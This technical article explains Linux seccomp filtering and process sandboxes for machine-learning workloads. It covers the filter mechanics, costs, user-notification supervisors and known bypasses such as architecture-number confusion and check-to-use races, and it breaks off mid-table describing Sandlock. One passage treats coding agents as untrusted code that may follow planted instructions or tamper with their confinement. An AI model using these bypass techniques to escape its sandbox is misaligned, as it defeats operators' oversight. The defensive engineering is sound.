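# System-call filtering and process sandboxes for machine-learning workloads

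## System calls and the workloads to be confined

System-call filtering limits the requests a running program can make to the operating system's kernel. On Linux the main mechanism is seccomp (short for "secure computing"), which web browsers, container managers and many servers use. People who run machine-learning software may want this restriction because the software consists largely of libraries they have never read, loads model files published by strangers, and increasingly runs code that a language model has just written. How much a filter helps depends on what the program needs from the kernel and on who controls the code.

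### What happens when Python reads a file

A process is a running program together with its memory and open resources. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It has full control of the hardware, and all processes on the machine share it. A process can add numbers in its own memory without help, but the processor stops it from directly accessing the disk, the network card or another process's memory. It needs a system call for these, which is a request to the kernel consisting of a number and up to six register-sized arguments. On 64-bit x86 machines, for example, 1 means write and 59 means execve, which replaces the program in a process with another. The process loads these values into processor registers and executes a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel code. The kernel then carries out or refuses the request and returns a result.

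Programmers seldom write any of this themselves. According to Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)*, programs generally go through wrapper functions in the C library, many of which do little more than copy the arguments into the right registers and pass back an error code if the call fails. In Python there are further layers on top. Take this line:

`text = Path("clinic.rst").read_text()`

Maloney (2024), in *gh-120754*, a change to the standard Python interpreter, recorded the system calls behind one such line, for a file of 343 bytes. With the change in place there were seven:

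| Call | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| openat | Open the file at this path for reading | 3 |
| fstat | Report the type and size of file 3 | Regular file, 343 bytes |
| ioctl | Report the terminal settings of file 3 | Error: it is not a terminal |
| lseek | Report the current position in file 3 | 0 |
| read | Read up to 344 bytes from file 3 | 343 bytes |
| read | Read one more byte | 0 bytes, the end of the file |
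| close | Release file 3 | Success |

The 3 is a file descriptor, which the Linux man-pages' *open(2)* defines as a small nonnegative integer that serves as an index into the process's table of open files. The kernel assigns the lowest free number, and 0, 1 and 2 usually stand for standard input, standard output and standard error. The path appears only in the openat call, and every later call refers to the file by its number. The descriptor keeps working even if someone deletes or replaces the file, and by default it stays open when the process switches to a new program through execve. Much of sandbox design relies on the fact that a process can therefore keep using an open file after it has lost the ability to open others.

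Once the text is in memory, Python can search it and a numerical library can multiply matrices without making a system call, so a filter does not affect that work.

### Two reasons to filter

*Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* (Kerrisk, 2018) counts about 400 system calls in Linux and describes each as a possible route of attack on the kernel. Most programs use only a small subset. A process's kernel attack surface is the kernel code it can reach, and whose flaws it could therefore trigger. Blocking the unused calls reduces this surface.

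A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of some resource, such as the list of running processes or the network interfaces. A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces and usually its own file tree and resource limits. It shares a kernel with everything else on the host, so a flaw in that kernel can let an attacker escape the container.

The first aim of filtering is to protect the kernel from exploitation. The second is to limit what a compromised or untrusted process can do while the kernel works as intended. A process normally inherits the permissions of the user who started it, so it can open that user's private keys and send them over the network without exploiting any flaw in the kernel. To do this, it uses a few of the most common system calls, which ordinary programs also need. An obscure call, on the other hand, may be useless for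 stealing files but lead to a memory error that gives an attacker control of the whole machine.

A filter is much better suited to the first aim. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes filtering as a tool for sandbox developers and leaves policy on information flow to other mechanisms. The second aim still depends on the first, because the kernel enforces the limits on files and networks, and an attacker who takes over the kernel can switch them off.

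### Four threat cases

Whom the operator distrusts varies with the workload, and so does the moment at which hostile code can first run.

A service with a vulnerable framework runs well-meant software on input from outside. For example, an image classifier might decode an uploaded picture crafted to exploit a memory error in the decoder. The operator trusts the model and the intentions of the framework's developers, but doesn't assume their code is free of bugs, and distrusts whoever sends the input. The process is sound until that input arrives, so its own startup code can install the filter. Once it arrives, the operator has to treat the whole process as potentially hostile.

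Some formats for saved models let the file run code while the framework loads it, so an attack through a model file does not require such a mistake. In this case, the operator distrusts the file's publisher and anyone who could have altered the file in transit, but trusts the interpreter, the framework and the loading script. The hostile code starts with all the powers of the process, so the restrictions must be in place before loading begins.

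When a language model writes the code, the workload itself is the untrusted program. A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files to carry out a task. Its commands may be harmful because the model made an error, pursued something its user did not want, or followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a document it read. The operator trusts the program that launches the commands and sets up their confinement, and the agent must not be able to interfere with that program. Coding agents are hard to confine because they may need compilers, package managers and test suites, and nobody can list in advance every system call these tools will make.

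When several customers share one machine, they trust the operator but not one another, and the operator trusts none of them. Everyone depends on the kernel or virtual-machine software to keep the customers apart. A customer can run any code and spend weeks looking for a kernel flaw. Protecting the kernel therefore comes first, because one successful exploit can expose everyone's data.

Real deployments mix these cases. A company that hosts coding agents for the public has the last two at once.

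### From tracing to seccomp

Monitors that check a program's system calls are older than seccomp. In 1996 Ian Goldberg and three colleagues at Berkeley described Janus, which used Solaris's tracing facility to stop a browser's helper programs at selected calls and refuse any that broke its policy. Some years later, Systrace let users write such policies for ordinary Unix programs. Systems of this type often had check-to-use races, in which data changes after the monitor checks it but before the kernel uses it.

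Seccomp grew out of plans for a business called cpushare, a network through which people could sell their idle processor time (LWN, *Securely renting out your CPU with Linux*, 2005). The sellers would have to run strangers' programs on their own computers. Andrea Arcangeli, a kernel developer at SuSE who was working on cpushare, was proposing a kernel patch by October 2004 (*Re: secure computing for 2.6.7*). Arcangeli argued for it again in January 2005, writing that a merge before the end of the year would be fundamental to the project (*seccomp for 2.6.11-rc1-bk8*).

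Another kernel developer, Molnar (2005), doubted that Linux needed seccomp. *Re: seccomp for 2.6.11-rc1-bk8* argued that ptrace, the interface that debuggers use to stop and inspect a process, could already restrict a program in this way. It could, but a ptrace sandbox depends on a second process that must intervene at every call, whereas seccomp puts a very short check in the kernel. Arcangeli had little interest in a general tool. In a passage that Linux Today's *KernelTrap* reprinted, the stated aim was to "keep it simple and obviously safe and as hard as possible to break".

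Linux 2.6.12 included the patch in 2005. It had a single setting, now called strict mode, and few users. In February 2009 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, still doubted that anyone used it. It was widely adopted only after Linux 3.5 added programmable filters in 2012, which let each program have its own list of permitted calls. By 2018, according to Kerrisk, the users included Chrome, OpenSSH, systemd and Docker.

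### A sandbox with almost no system calls

Strict mode is still in the kernel. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a thread in strict mode may call only read, write, _exit and sigreturn, the last of which lets a program resume after it has handled a signal. If the thread makes any other call, the kernel terminates it. The C library's exit function uses exit_group, which strict mode forbids, so the kernel terminates a program that tries to finish in the ordinary way. The program has to make the bare exit call instead.

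In the ACM Queue column *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh (2025) use strict mode to confine library code that turns explicit inputs into explicit outputs. They call the result a "filter sandbox", after the Unix term for a program that reads standard input and writes standard output. The name does not refer to programmable seccomp filters. Their smallest example is a library function that sums an array of integers.

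The trusted application creates two pipes, which are one-way channels between processes, and starts a child process. The child attaches the pipes to its descriptors 0 and 1, then executes a small driver program with an empty set of environment variables so that no information enters through them. The driver switches to strict mode, reads the array from descriptor 0, calls the unmodified sum function and writes the total to descriptor 1. The parent writes the integers into one pipe and reads the total from the other.

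If a crafted array exploited a bug in the function and took over the child, the attacker still could not open a file, connect to the network or start a program. The remaining risks are mostly wasted processor time and false or malicious output. The child could spin in a loop, and an ordinary alarm signal would not reliably stop it, because sigreturn can be used to block most signals. Linux man-pages recommend a hard limit on processor time or a timer that sends SIGKILL, which cannot be blocked. A hijacked compression library could also replace a message with another before compressing it, or return bytes designed to exploit the parent. The parent in the example therefore treats the child's output as untrusted. It checks whether the child exited normally by using the part of the status that the kernel sets, not the part supplied by the child.

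Kelly and Fuh then did the same for zlib, a widely used compression library. Adapting the driver was easy because zlib's developers already supply one that works as a Unix filter. Getting it to run was harder because Linux programs normally load shared libraries at startup and sometimes later, which involves forbidden calls. Address-space layout randomization, a defence that varies where code and data sit in memory, also involves forbidden calls, as does the standard memory allocator when it needs more memory from the kernel. Kelly and Fuh therefore built zlib into the executable and gave it a small allocator that hands out memory set aside in advance.

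Even this sandbox can leak data. A malicious library can include a constructor, a function that runs before the main program and hence before strict mode begins. In the demonstration, the constructor opens a file, and the sum function later uses a permitted call to write the data through the open descriptor. Kelly and Fuh therefore limit their claims to libraries that are vulnerable but honest, the first of the four threat cases. Code can also learn the time without entering the kernel, through a small helper library that Linux maps into each process, and can get random numbers from a processor instruction. If the child crashes, the kernel may pass a copy of the child's memory to a crash-reporting program, even though the child made no system call. Kelly and Fuh conclude that such a sandbox is probably better at hindering vandalism than at stopping every leak, and that it likely burdens attackers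 more than the defender.

### Why a machine-learning process needs more

An ordinary machine-learning process could not run in strict mode. Strict mode permits only the two reads among the seven calls behind the Python line above, and openat comes first, so the kernel would kill the process before it read anything. Importing a framework requires opening many more files and mapping shared libraries into memory. Tensors need memory whose size often depends on the input, worker threads must start and wait for one another, and the GPU driver takes most of its commands through ioctl. The zlib remedy of building everything into one executable with a fixed amount of memory is hardly practical for a Python interpreter and the libraries it loads.

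A process could finish all its preparation and enter strict mode just before the first untrusted input. This might work for a small model that runs on one processor thread in preallocated memory, and it would suit the case of the vulnerable framework. It fails with more threads because strict mode restricts only the thread that requests it. The unrestricted threads share that thread's memory, so if it is hijacked, it could alter the data they rely on. The approach also comes too late for a model file that carries code, since that code runs during the preparation. A coding agent's commands need execve from the start, because nearly everything the agent does involves running other programs.

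## How Linux checks a call against a filter

Since Linux 3.5, a process has been able to supply its own rules in place of strict mode's fixed list. The rules are a small program, called a seccomp filter, that the kernel runs when the process makes a system call. The filter's return value determines what happens to the call. Most filters are allow lists, which permit the listed calls and refuse all others.

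### From registers to a verdict

To open a network socket, a 64-bit program on an x86 machine makes the system call socket, which is number 41 in Chromium's *Linux System Call Table*. The program puts 41 in the register rax and the arguments in rdi, rsi and rdx, the first three of the six argument registers, and then enters the kernel.

Before the kernel starts the code behind call 41, it checks whether the calling thread has a seccomp mode. If the thread has a filter, the kernel copies the request into a 64-byte record, struct seccomp_data:

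| Field | Size | Meaning | Value for this call |
|---|---|---|---|
| nr | 32 bits | Number of the system call | 41 |
| arch | 32 bits | Code for the architecture whose calling convention the program used | 0xC000003E, 64-bit x86 |
| instruction_pointer | 64 bits | Address of the instruction that made the call | An address in the program or its C library |
| args[0] to args[5] | 64 bits each | Contents of the six argument registers | 2 (IPv4), 1 (a stream connection), 0 (the default protocol), then whatever the other registers hold |

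The Linux kernel checks calls against filters in *linux/kernel/seccomp.c*. After filling in the record, it looks in a cache of calls that the thread's filters always allow. If the call is not there, the kernel runs every filter attached to the thread, newest first, and acts on the strictest result. If that result allows the call, the kernel runs the code for socket as it would have without a filter.

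The record contains only what was in the registers. When an argument is a memory address, as with the path in openat, the filter receives the address but cannot read the text stored there. A filter can use the instruction pointer to accept calls only from a trusted part of the program. According to the Linux man-pages, such a filter should probably also restrict mmap and mprotect, since a program can use those calls to change what its memory contains and defeat the check.

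### The language of filters

Filters use classic BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a very simple machine language that Steven McCanne and Van Jacobson described in 1992 for selecting network packets. A seccomp filter can load a 32-bit word from the 64-byte record, do arithmetic on it, compare it with a constant, jump and return a result. It has two 32-bit registers and a little scratch memory. Because each load reads only 32 bits, a full check of a 64-bit argument usually takes at least two loads and two comparisons, one of each per half (Perot, 2024, *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*).

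Jumps can only go forward, so a filter cannot loop and always finishes. One filter may have at most 4,096 instructions. All the filters on a thread may total at most 32,768, counting four extra instructions for each filter already in place. The kernel checks the program at installation and rejects it if it contains an unknown instruction or a load from outside the record. A filter keeps no data between calls, so the same record always produces the same result.

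These limits make it reasonable for the kernel to accept filters from ordinary users. Seccomp still accepts only classic BPF, although much of the rest of the kernel has moved to the more powerful extended BPF. Few developers need to write filters by hand, because the libseccomp library generates them from a list of rules.

### The eight possible results

A filter returns a 32-bit value. The upper half is an action, and the lower half can carry extra data, such as an error number. In order of precedence, the actions are as follows, without the prefix SECCOMP_RET_ that they have in the source code:

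| Action | Effect on the call | Effect on the process |
|---|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | The kernel does not run it | Every thread ends, as though a SIGSYS signal had killed the process, and no signal handler can prevent this |
| KILL_THREAD | The kernel does not run it | Only the calling thread ends |
| TRAP | The kernel does not run it | The thread receives a SIGSYS signal, and its handler can see which call it attempted and supply a result |
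| ERRNO | The kernel does not run it | The call returns the error number in the filter's data |
| USER_NOTIF | The kernel passes the decision to a supervisor, a separate trusted process | The thread waits for the answer, or gets the error ENOSYS ("not implemented") if there is no supervisor |
| TRACE | The kernel notifies a ptrace tracer, which can change or skip the call | The thread waits for the tracer, or gets ENOSYS if there is none |
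| LOG | The kernel runs it and makes a log entry | None |
| ALLOW | The kernel runs it | None |

The kernel treats an unknown action as KILL_PROCESS, so a mistake in the return value does not open the filter.

Whether a filter should kill a process or return an error depends on what the operator expects. Well-written programs can often handle an error. Chromium's developers, for example, expect programs that use newer calls to test for them at run time and fall back to something else. But returning an error leaves a hijacked process running and able to try other calls. Killing a single thread is a poor compromise, because the remaining threads may wait for a lock that the killed thread held or use data that it left half-written.

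Before Linux 4.8, a confined process that could trace another process could use TRACE to escape the sandbox. The kernel did not check a call again after the tracer changed it, so the process could turn a permitted call into a forbidden one. In the current source code, the kernel reloads the registers and runs the filters again, but the Linux kernel documentation still describes the old behaviour.

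### Installing, inheriting and stacking

A thread installs a filter by passing it to the kernel with the seccomp call or the older prctl call. The thread must have either CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege, or the no_new_privs flag. Any thread can set this flag on itself, and the programs it starts afterward cannot gain privileges that the thread did not have.

The requirement prevents an attack on programs that run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. Such a program might start as the superuser and then call setuid to switch to an ordinary account. Before starting the program, an attacker could install a filter that skips setuid and returns 0, the code for success. The program would then continue as if the switch had worked while still running as the superuser, and might do something dangerous on the attacker's behalf.

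Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in place when a process switches to another program through execve. A launcher can therefore install a filter and then start an unmodified program under it. If the launcher starts a coding agent's shell this way, the same filter applies to the compilers and test suites that the shell runs. The filter must permit execve, or the launcher cannot start the shell.

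A new filter normally covers only the thread that installs it and any threads that thread creates later, so it does not cover worker threads that a machine-learning library has already started. The installation flag SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_TSYNC extends the filter to all existing threads, which strict mode cannot do. If one of those threads has already added its own filter, the kernel installs nothing and reports which thread caused the failure.

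A process can add filters if the existing ones permit the seccomp or prctl call, but it cannot remove any. For each system call, the kernel starts with ALLOW as the provisional result and replaces it whenever a filter returns an action of higher precedence. If a container manager's filter makes mount fail with an error and a program in the container adds a filter that allows mount, mount still fails. The program can only add restrictions, as it might after startup when it no longer needs to open files.

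This guarantee holds for the actions that refuse a call outright, but not for TRACE. In the current source code, a process could add a filter that returns USER_NOTIF where an older one returns TRACE. USER_NOTIF has higher precedence, so the kernel would not notify the tracer. If the process also controlled the new supervisor, it could use the supervisor to let the call proceed. A sandbox that relies on a tracer should therefore stop the process from installing more filters.

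There are two other exceptions, both of little use to an attacker. The kernel lets through the calls that its tracing feature, uprobes, inserts into programs. Kernels that support saving a running process to disk also let a suitably privileged tracer suspend filtering.

### A small filter, worked through

A simple network client on 64-bit x86 installs the following filter after startup. The filter lets the client create sockets only for communication on the same machine (address family 1) or over IPv4 (family 2).

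```
1  if arch is not 0xC000003E:                   kill the process
2  if nr is 0, 1, 3, 11, 42, 102 or 231:        allow
3  if nr is not 41:                             fail with EPERM
4  if the lower half of args[0] is 1 or 2:      allow
5  otherwise:                                   fail with EAFNOSUPPORT
```

The numbers in line 2 stand for read, write, close, munmap (which releases memory), connect, getuid (which reports the user's ID) and exit_group. A direct translation into BPF takes 18 instructions. A real client would need a longer list, if only to obtain more memory.

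First, the client calls write to send a message. The record contains the architecture code for 64-bit x86 and system-call number 1. Line 1 does not apply, line 2 matches, and the kernel sends the message. The filter does not check the arguments, so the client may write to any descriptor it holds.

Next, an attacker who has taken over the client calls socket with family 38, AF_ALG, which gives programs access to cryptographic code inside the kernel. The client has no reason to use this code. The system-call number is 41, so the filter passes lines 2 and 3 and loads the lower half of the first argument. Because 38 is neither 1 nor 2, the call returns EAFNOSUPPORT, the usual error for an unsupported family, and the cryptographic code never runs. With family 2, the same call would have succeeded at line 4.

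Finally, the attacker calls execve to start a shell. Its number, 59, is not in line 2 and is not 41, so line 3 makes the call fail with EPERM ("operation not permitted"). The filter blocks the call without checking which program the attacker wanted to start.

Line 4 checks only the lower half of the argument because socket takes a 32-bit family number and the kernel ignores the upper half of the register. Suppose a different filter allowed every family except 38 and compared all 64 bits. An attacker could pass 0x100000026, whose lower 32 bits equal 38 but whose full value does not. The filter would allow the call, and the kernel would open the forbidden socket. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend allow lists partly because an attacker can often write a forbidden value in another form, which an allow list would refuse. An allow list also refuses calls that future kernels add, whereas a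 deny list allows them until someone updates it.

### One number, two meanings

Without line 1, the attacker could still start the shell by making a 32-bit call. Most 64-bit x86 kernels can also run 32-bit programs, which use different call numbers. A 64-bit process can make a 32-bit call by executing a different instruction.

Number 11 is munmap in the 64-bit table but execve in the 32-bit table that W3Challs publishes. If the filter checked only the number, the attacker could make a 32-bit call with number 11. The filter would allow it as munmap, which harmlessly releases memory, but the kernel would run execve and start the shell. The attacker could also use number 102 to get around the rule on sockets. It is getuid for 64-bit programs, but Montana State University's *Linux System Call Table* lists it as socketcall for 32-bit ones. That call can create a socket of any family, and it takes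 the family from memory that the filter cannot read.

Seccomp's strict mode once had this flaw. According to *CVE-2009-0835 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, strict mode mishandled processes that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit calls in Linux 2.6.28.7 and earlier. A 32-bit process could make 64-bit call 4, stat, which reports information about a file. Strict mode allowed the call because number 4 in its 32-bit list was write. A 64-bit process could likewise make 32-bit call 15, chmod, which changes a file's permissions, because 15 is the 64-bit number for sigreturn.

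The architecture code doesn't distinguish every calling convention. A third convention on the same processors, x32, has the same code as ordinary 64-bit calls and marks its calls by setting bit 30 of the call number. A filter that lists forbidden calls must therefore forbid both versions of each number, or refuse every number with that bit set. The example needs no extra line for x32, since a number with bit 30 set matches nothing on its list of allowed calls.

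### What the checks cost

A filter adds work to every system call, and early filters often compared the call number with one entry after another. In 2020, Skarlatos, Chen and colleagues, in *Draco*, measured the effect on programs in Docker containers under Linux 5.3. They ran eight applications, including web servers and databases, and a set of small tests that exercise the kernel heavily. The average increases in running time or latency over the same programs without a filter were:

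| Filter | Applications | Small tests |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's default: 358 permitted calls, few argument checks | 5% | 12% |
| Only the calls that the program uses | 4% | 9% |
| The same calls, with only the argument values that the program uses | 14% | 25% |
| The previous filter, run twice | 21% | 42% |

The shorter list of calls saved little time, while argument checks more than tripled the overhead for the applications. Skarlatos and colleagues had turned on the kernel's compiler for BPF, which many distributions left off by default, so filters could be slower there. They had also turned off several defences against processor flaws, which makes system calls faster and probably made the filter's share of the time look larger.

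The Draco paper found that programs tend to repeat the same system calls. Twenty calls made up 86% of all the calls in the applications, often with only a few different sets of arguments. Because a filter always returns the same result for the same record, that result can be reused. Draco stores each combination of call and arguments that has passed and skips the filter when the combination comes up again. A version in the kernel reduced the overhead of the third filter in the table from 14% to 10% for the applications, and from 25% to 18% for the small tests. A version with new processor hardware, tested only in simulation, performed within 1% of no filtering.

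Linux soon adopted a simpler cache. Corbet (2020) describes in *Constant-action bitmaps for seccomp()* how Kees Cook and YiFei Zhu arrived at it through competing patches. When a process installs a filter, the kernel checks it once for every call number. If the filter allows a call based only on its number and the architecture, the kernel sets a bit for that call. Later calls with that number go ahead without running the filter. A second filter can clear bits but cannot set new ones, because added filters can only tighten restrictions.

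In the cover letter to the *seccomp* patches, Zhu (2020) reports timings for getpid, which does almost nothing and so makes the overhead easy to see. The call took 646 nanoseconds without a filter, 675 with one or two cached filters, 732 when the kernel had to run three filters in full, and 752 when it had to run four. These filters were trivial, so a filter with a long list of comparisons would have gained more from the cache.

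Linux 5.11 added the cache. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.11-rc1'* describes the overhead of many real filters as now O(1), meaning it no longer grows with the length of the list. In the example above, the kernel now allows write without running any BPF, but it still runs the filter for socket because the result depends on an argument. Zhu's cover letter also mentions work on caching argument values, as Draco does, but the kernel source of April 2026 has only the simpler cache.

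Argument checks are thus the main remaining source of overhead, and gVisor uses many of them. gVisor is a user-space kernel that handles a workload's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host kernel. It also puts a seccomp filter on its own process in case an attacker takes it over. To measure the filter's overhead, Perot replaced it with one that allows every call and timed the build of a software library. The build finished up to 3.4 seconds (about 3.6%) sooner. The filter accounted for up to about 15% of the time that gVisor added to the build.

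gVisor's developers then rearranged the filter. They put the uncached calls that gVisor makes most often at the top, starting with futex, which threads use to wait for one another. In a trace of a database test, futex made up more than half of the calls. The developers also merged repeated checks and removed instructions that could never run. The filter shrank to less than a quarter of its former length, and its cost fell by about 29% in a test that imitated gVisor's mix of calls. Since filtering had been only a small part of the total, the library build became about 1% faster.

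GPU programs gained more, because the improvements helped ioctl most. CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs, sends commands to the driver through ioctl, so gVisor must check the command code against a long list each time. In 2024 it still searched this list entry by entry. How the filter arranges its checks therefore matters more for programs that send many small commands to a GPU than for most others.

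### Why a filter is not a sandbox

The small client shows why filtering "isn't a sandbox", in the words of the kernel documentation. Suppose the client opens the user's private key before installing the filter, and an attacker then takes over the client. The attacker can read the key, create an IPv4 socket, connect to a server anywhere and write the key to it. The filter allows all these calls, and the client needs most of them for its normal work.

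Choosing different numbers would not solve this. The filter can block `connect` entirely, but it cannot allow connections to only one server, because the server's address is in memory and the filter receives only a pointer to it. It can restrict `write` to certain descriptor numbers, but it cannot determine which file or connection a number refers to. It also cannot block network use only after the process has read a secret, because it keeps no state between calls.

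The kernel documentation suggests other mechanisms for such decisions, including Linux security modules, which are kernel components that check access to objects such as files and sockets. It also warns that people can mistake an elaborate filter for a more complete sandbox than it is. Even a filter with many argument checks examines only the register values of each call, although it looks like a policy on what a program may do with its data.

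The filter protects the kernel by limiting the client to eight of the roughly 400 system calls. An attacker inside the client therefore cannot exploit a flaw in mount, ptrace or the AF_ALG sockets. The attacker could still exploit a flaw in the IPv4 code or in the kernel code that handles writes to the client's open descriptors.

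## Arguments and requests that the filter cannot read

File paths are hidden from a filter in the same way as the server's address in the small client's `connect` call. Suppose a training script opens its data:

`openat(AT_FDCWD, "/data/train.csv", O_RDONLY)`

In an openat call, the first argument register holds -100, which means that relative paths start at the current directory. The second holds the memory address of the path, and the third holds the flags, where 0 means read-only. A filter can use the flags to refuse to open any file for writing, but it cannot read the path at the address, so it cannot distinguish the training data from the user's private key. A list of safe addresses would not help, because the script may put another path at the same address before its next call.

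The program name in execve and the destination in sendto are also in memory, as are the details of most commands to GPU drivers. Some newer system calls take a pointer to a structure, which lets kernel developers add fields later. One of them, clone3, creates processes and threads, and its flags decide whether a new process gets its own namespaces. A filter cannot read these flags, but it can read the flags of the older clone call, which are passed in a register. Gravi and Berrangé therefore made Docker's default filter answer clone3 with ENOSYS, the error for a missing system call. Programs then fall back to clone, and the filter can check its flags.

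Checking a call's argument works only if no other call can do the same job in a way the filter cannot inspect. In 2026 an attacker in a container could exploit a kernel flaw called Copy Fail by creating an AF_ALG cryptographic socket. Docker changed its default filter to block socket calls with AF_ALG as the first argument. The change was not enough, because 64-bit x86 Linux has other ways to create sockets, such as the 32-bit call socketcall.

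### Why the filter does not follow the pointer

The kernel could let a filter read the memory behind a pointer. Suppose it did, and a filter allowed a process to open /tmp/foo and nothing else. A hostile process with two threads could still open the system's password file, provided its user had permission to read it. P is an address in the memory that the threads share:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Kernel |
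|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes "/tmp/foo" at P and calls openat with P | | |
| 2 | Waits | | Runs the filter, which reads "/tmp/foo" at P and allows the call |
| 3 | Waits | Writes "/etc/shadow" at P | |
| 4 | Waits | | Runs the code for openat, which reads the path at P and opens /etc/shadow |
| 5 | Receives a descriptor for /etc/shadow | | |

This is a check-to-use race. Thread B has to write in the short gap between steps 2 and 4, but the process can retry any number of times.

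The example comes from *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003), which describes building a later version of Janus for Linux. In that version, a kernel module paused each sensitive call and asked a separate program whether to allow it. Garfinkel explains that arguments in registers were safe from the race because the kernel copies them as soon as the call begins. However, the kernel leaves paths and network addresses in the process's memory until just before it uses them. The attack therefore works only if something else, such as another thread, a process with shared memory or a debugger, can change that memory in the meantime.

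Garfinkel tried or considered several remedies. An early version of Janus copied the arguments into a read-only region of the process's own memory and had to stop the process from making that region writable again. The later version copied them into a kernel buffer and changed the thread's registers to point there, so that Janus and the system call read the same copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of a kernel module of under 2,000 lines. It also carried a risk: a call allowed to fetch its arguments from kernel memory could expose that memory if the module failed to redirect a pointer. A simpler option was to refuse arguments in shared memory. This seemed practical in 2003, when few Linux programs used threads, but a machine-learning framework would hardly run under that rule.

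Even a path that nobody can change may lead to a different file a moment later. In another of Garfinkel's examples, a process in the directory /tmp/foo/bar asks to open "../../etc/shadow". Janus resolves this to /tmp/etc/shadow, which its policy allows. Before the kernel opens the file, a second process moves the directory to /tmp/bar. Two levels up is now the root directory, so the kernel opens /etc/shadow. An attacker can do something similar by changing a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path. File rules are therefore safest when the kernel applies them to the file it has found, as Landlock does.

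The Linux kernel documentation presents a filter's inability to follow pointers as protection against these races. In 2020, developers discussed extending seccomp to the data that arguments directly point to (Openwall, 2020), but filters can still read only the registers.

### Asking another process

A filter can instead refer a call to a supervisor, which can inspect much more than the filter can. To set up this mechanism, called user notification, the process installs its filter with the flag SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_NEW_LISTENER. The kernel returns a descriptor for receiving notifications, and the process passes it to the supervisor, for example over a local socket. The filter can then return USER_NOTIF for any call that needs the supervisor's decision.

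The manual page Arch Linux's *seccomp_unotify(2)* works through an example in which the filter refers every mkdir call, which creates a directory. When the process calls mkdir with the path "/tmp/x", the following happens:

1. The filter returns USER_NOTIF. The kernel does not run mkdir, and the calling thread sleeps inside the kernel.
2. The supervisor reads a message from its descriptor. The message contains the record that the filter saw, the ID of the waiting thread and a cookie, which is a number that identifies this notification.
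3. The supervisor opens a special file, /proc/*thread ID*/mem, through which Linux exposes the thread's memory. It reads "/tmp/x" at the address in the record and decides what to do.
4. The supervisor sends a reply with the same cookie, and the thread wakes up with the result.

The reply can be an error or a made-up result, or it can tell the kernel to run the original call. The example supervisor uses all three. It creates directories under /tmp/ itself and reports the outcome, lets the kernel handle paths that begin with "./", and returns an error for everything else. The kernel passes on whatever value the supervisor chooses, so a successful mkdir of "/tmp/x" returns 6, the length of the path, instead of the usual 0.

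Container managers, unlike sandboxes, needed a way to carry out some operations that a program in a container lacks the privilege to perform, such as mounting a disk. A supervisor outside the container can check that the request is harmless and mount the disk on the program's behalf.

The supervisor can get the wrong data when it reads another process's memory. If the waiting thread dies, Linux might give its ID to a new thread, and the supervisor would then read the wrong memory. If a signal interrupts the waiting thread, the thread could abandon the call, go on to other work and overwrite the path before the supervisor reads it. The supervisor can check with the kernel whether the cookie is still valid, which means that the thread is still waiting in the same call. It should check once after opening the memory file and again after reading from it, before it uses what it read.

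Kernel developers have added several features to make notifications more useful or more reliable:

| Flag or operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| SECCOMP_USER_NOTIF_FLAG_CONTINUE (Linux 5.5) | The reply tells the kernel to run the original call |
| SECCOMP_IOCTL_NOTIF_ADDFD (Linux 5.9) | The supervisor places a copy of one of its own open descriptors in the process |
| SECCOMP_ADDFD_FLAG_SEND (Linux 5.14) | The supervisor places the descriptor and replies in one step, so none is left behind if the thread abandons the call |
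| SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_WAIT_KILLABLE_RECV (Linux 5.19) | Once the supervisor has received the message, only a fatal signal can interrupt the waiting thread |
| SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_RESTART_BEFORE_RECV | If a signal arrives before the supervisor has received the message, the kernel runs the signal handler and then starts the call again |

The fourth feature helps with slow operations such as mounting a disk, which repeated signals could otherwise keep interrupting. *Support specs.LinuxSeccompFlagWaitKillableRecv* (kolyshkin, 2026) added it to runc, the program that Docker uses to start containers, only in March 2026. The restart flag is even newer, and with it repeated signals can postpone a call indefinitely. The signal handler may also have changed the arguments, so the supervisor must check the restarted call again.

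### Why the original call should not continue

Suppose the supervisor reads "/tmp/foo", approves it and replies with the CONTINUE flag. The kernel then runs openat, which reads the path from the process's memory again. By then, thread B may have changed the path to "/etc/shadow". This is the same race as in the timeline, but the gap is wider because the supervisor has to wake up, read the path and reply before the call goes ahead.

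For this reason, Arch Linux's manual page warns that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". It advises supervisors to let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism would stop a harmful version of it. For example, a container manager can safely let a program mount a temporary file system in memory, which the program already has the privilege to do. If another thread changes this into a disk mount, the kernel's privilege check blocks it.

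The warning does not hold for a supervisor that never lets the call continue. It copies the argument into its own memory, checks the copy, uses it to carry out the operation and returns the result. If the process later changes the original argument, the operation is unaffected because the supervisor does not read it again. For openat, the supervisor opens the file itself and uses ADDFD to place the descriptor in the process.

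A supervisor that opens files on behalf of a process must behave as the kernel would have behaved for that process. This is difficult because the process may have a different current directory from the supervisor, or even a different root directory. The path /proc/self refers to whichever process uses it, so a supervisor that opens a file there gets information about itself. Garfinkel reports that Janus at first interpreted paths outside the kernel and got this wrong. The kernel also checks the supervisor's permissions instead of the process's, so a process can trick a more privileged supervisor into handing over files that the process could never have opened.

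Calls that wait also need extra care. If the supervisor takes over accept, which waits for an incoming connection, a signal may interrupt the process's call while the supervisor is still waiting and holding the port. The kernel does not notify the supervisor of this, so the supervisor has to keep checking whether the process is still waiting for the result.

### Sandlock's division of labour

Sandlock is an open-source sandbox for the commands that coding agents run on a developer's own computer. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, wanted to confine these commands without administrator rights or container images, and with so little delay that an agent could start dozens of them a minute. Their rule is to make each decision at the earliest point where a sound decision is possible:

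| Decision | When the answer is known | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which directories a command may read or change, and which TCP ports it may use | Before the command starts | Landlock |
| Which system calls are always forbidden | Before the command starts | A seccomp filter |
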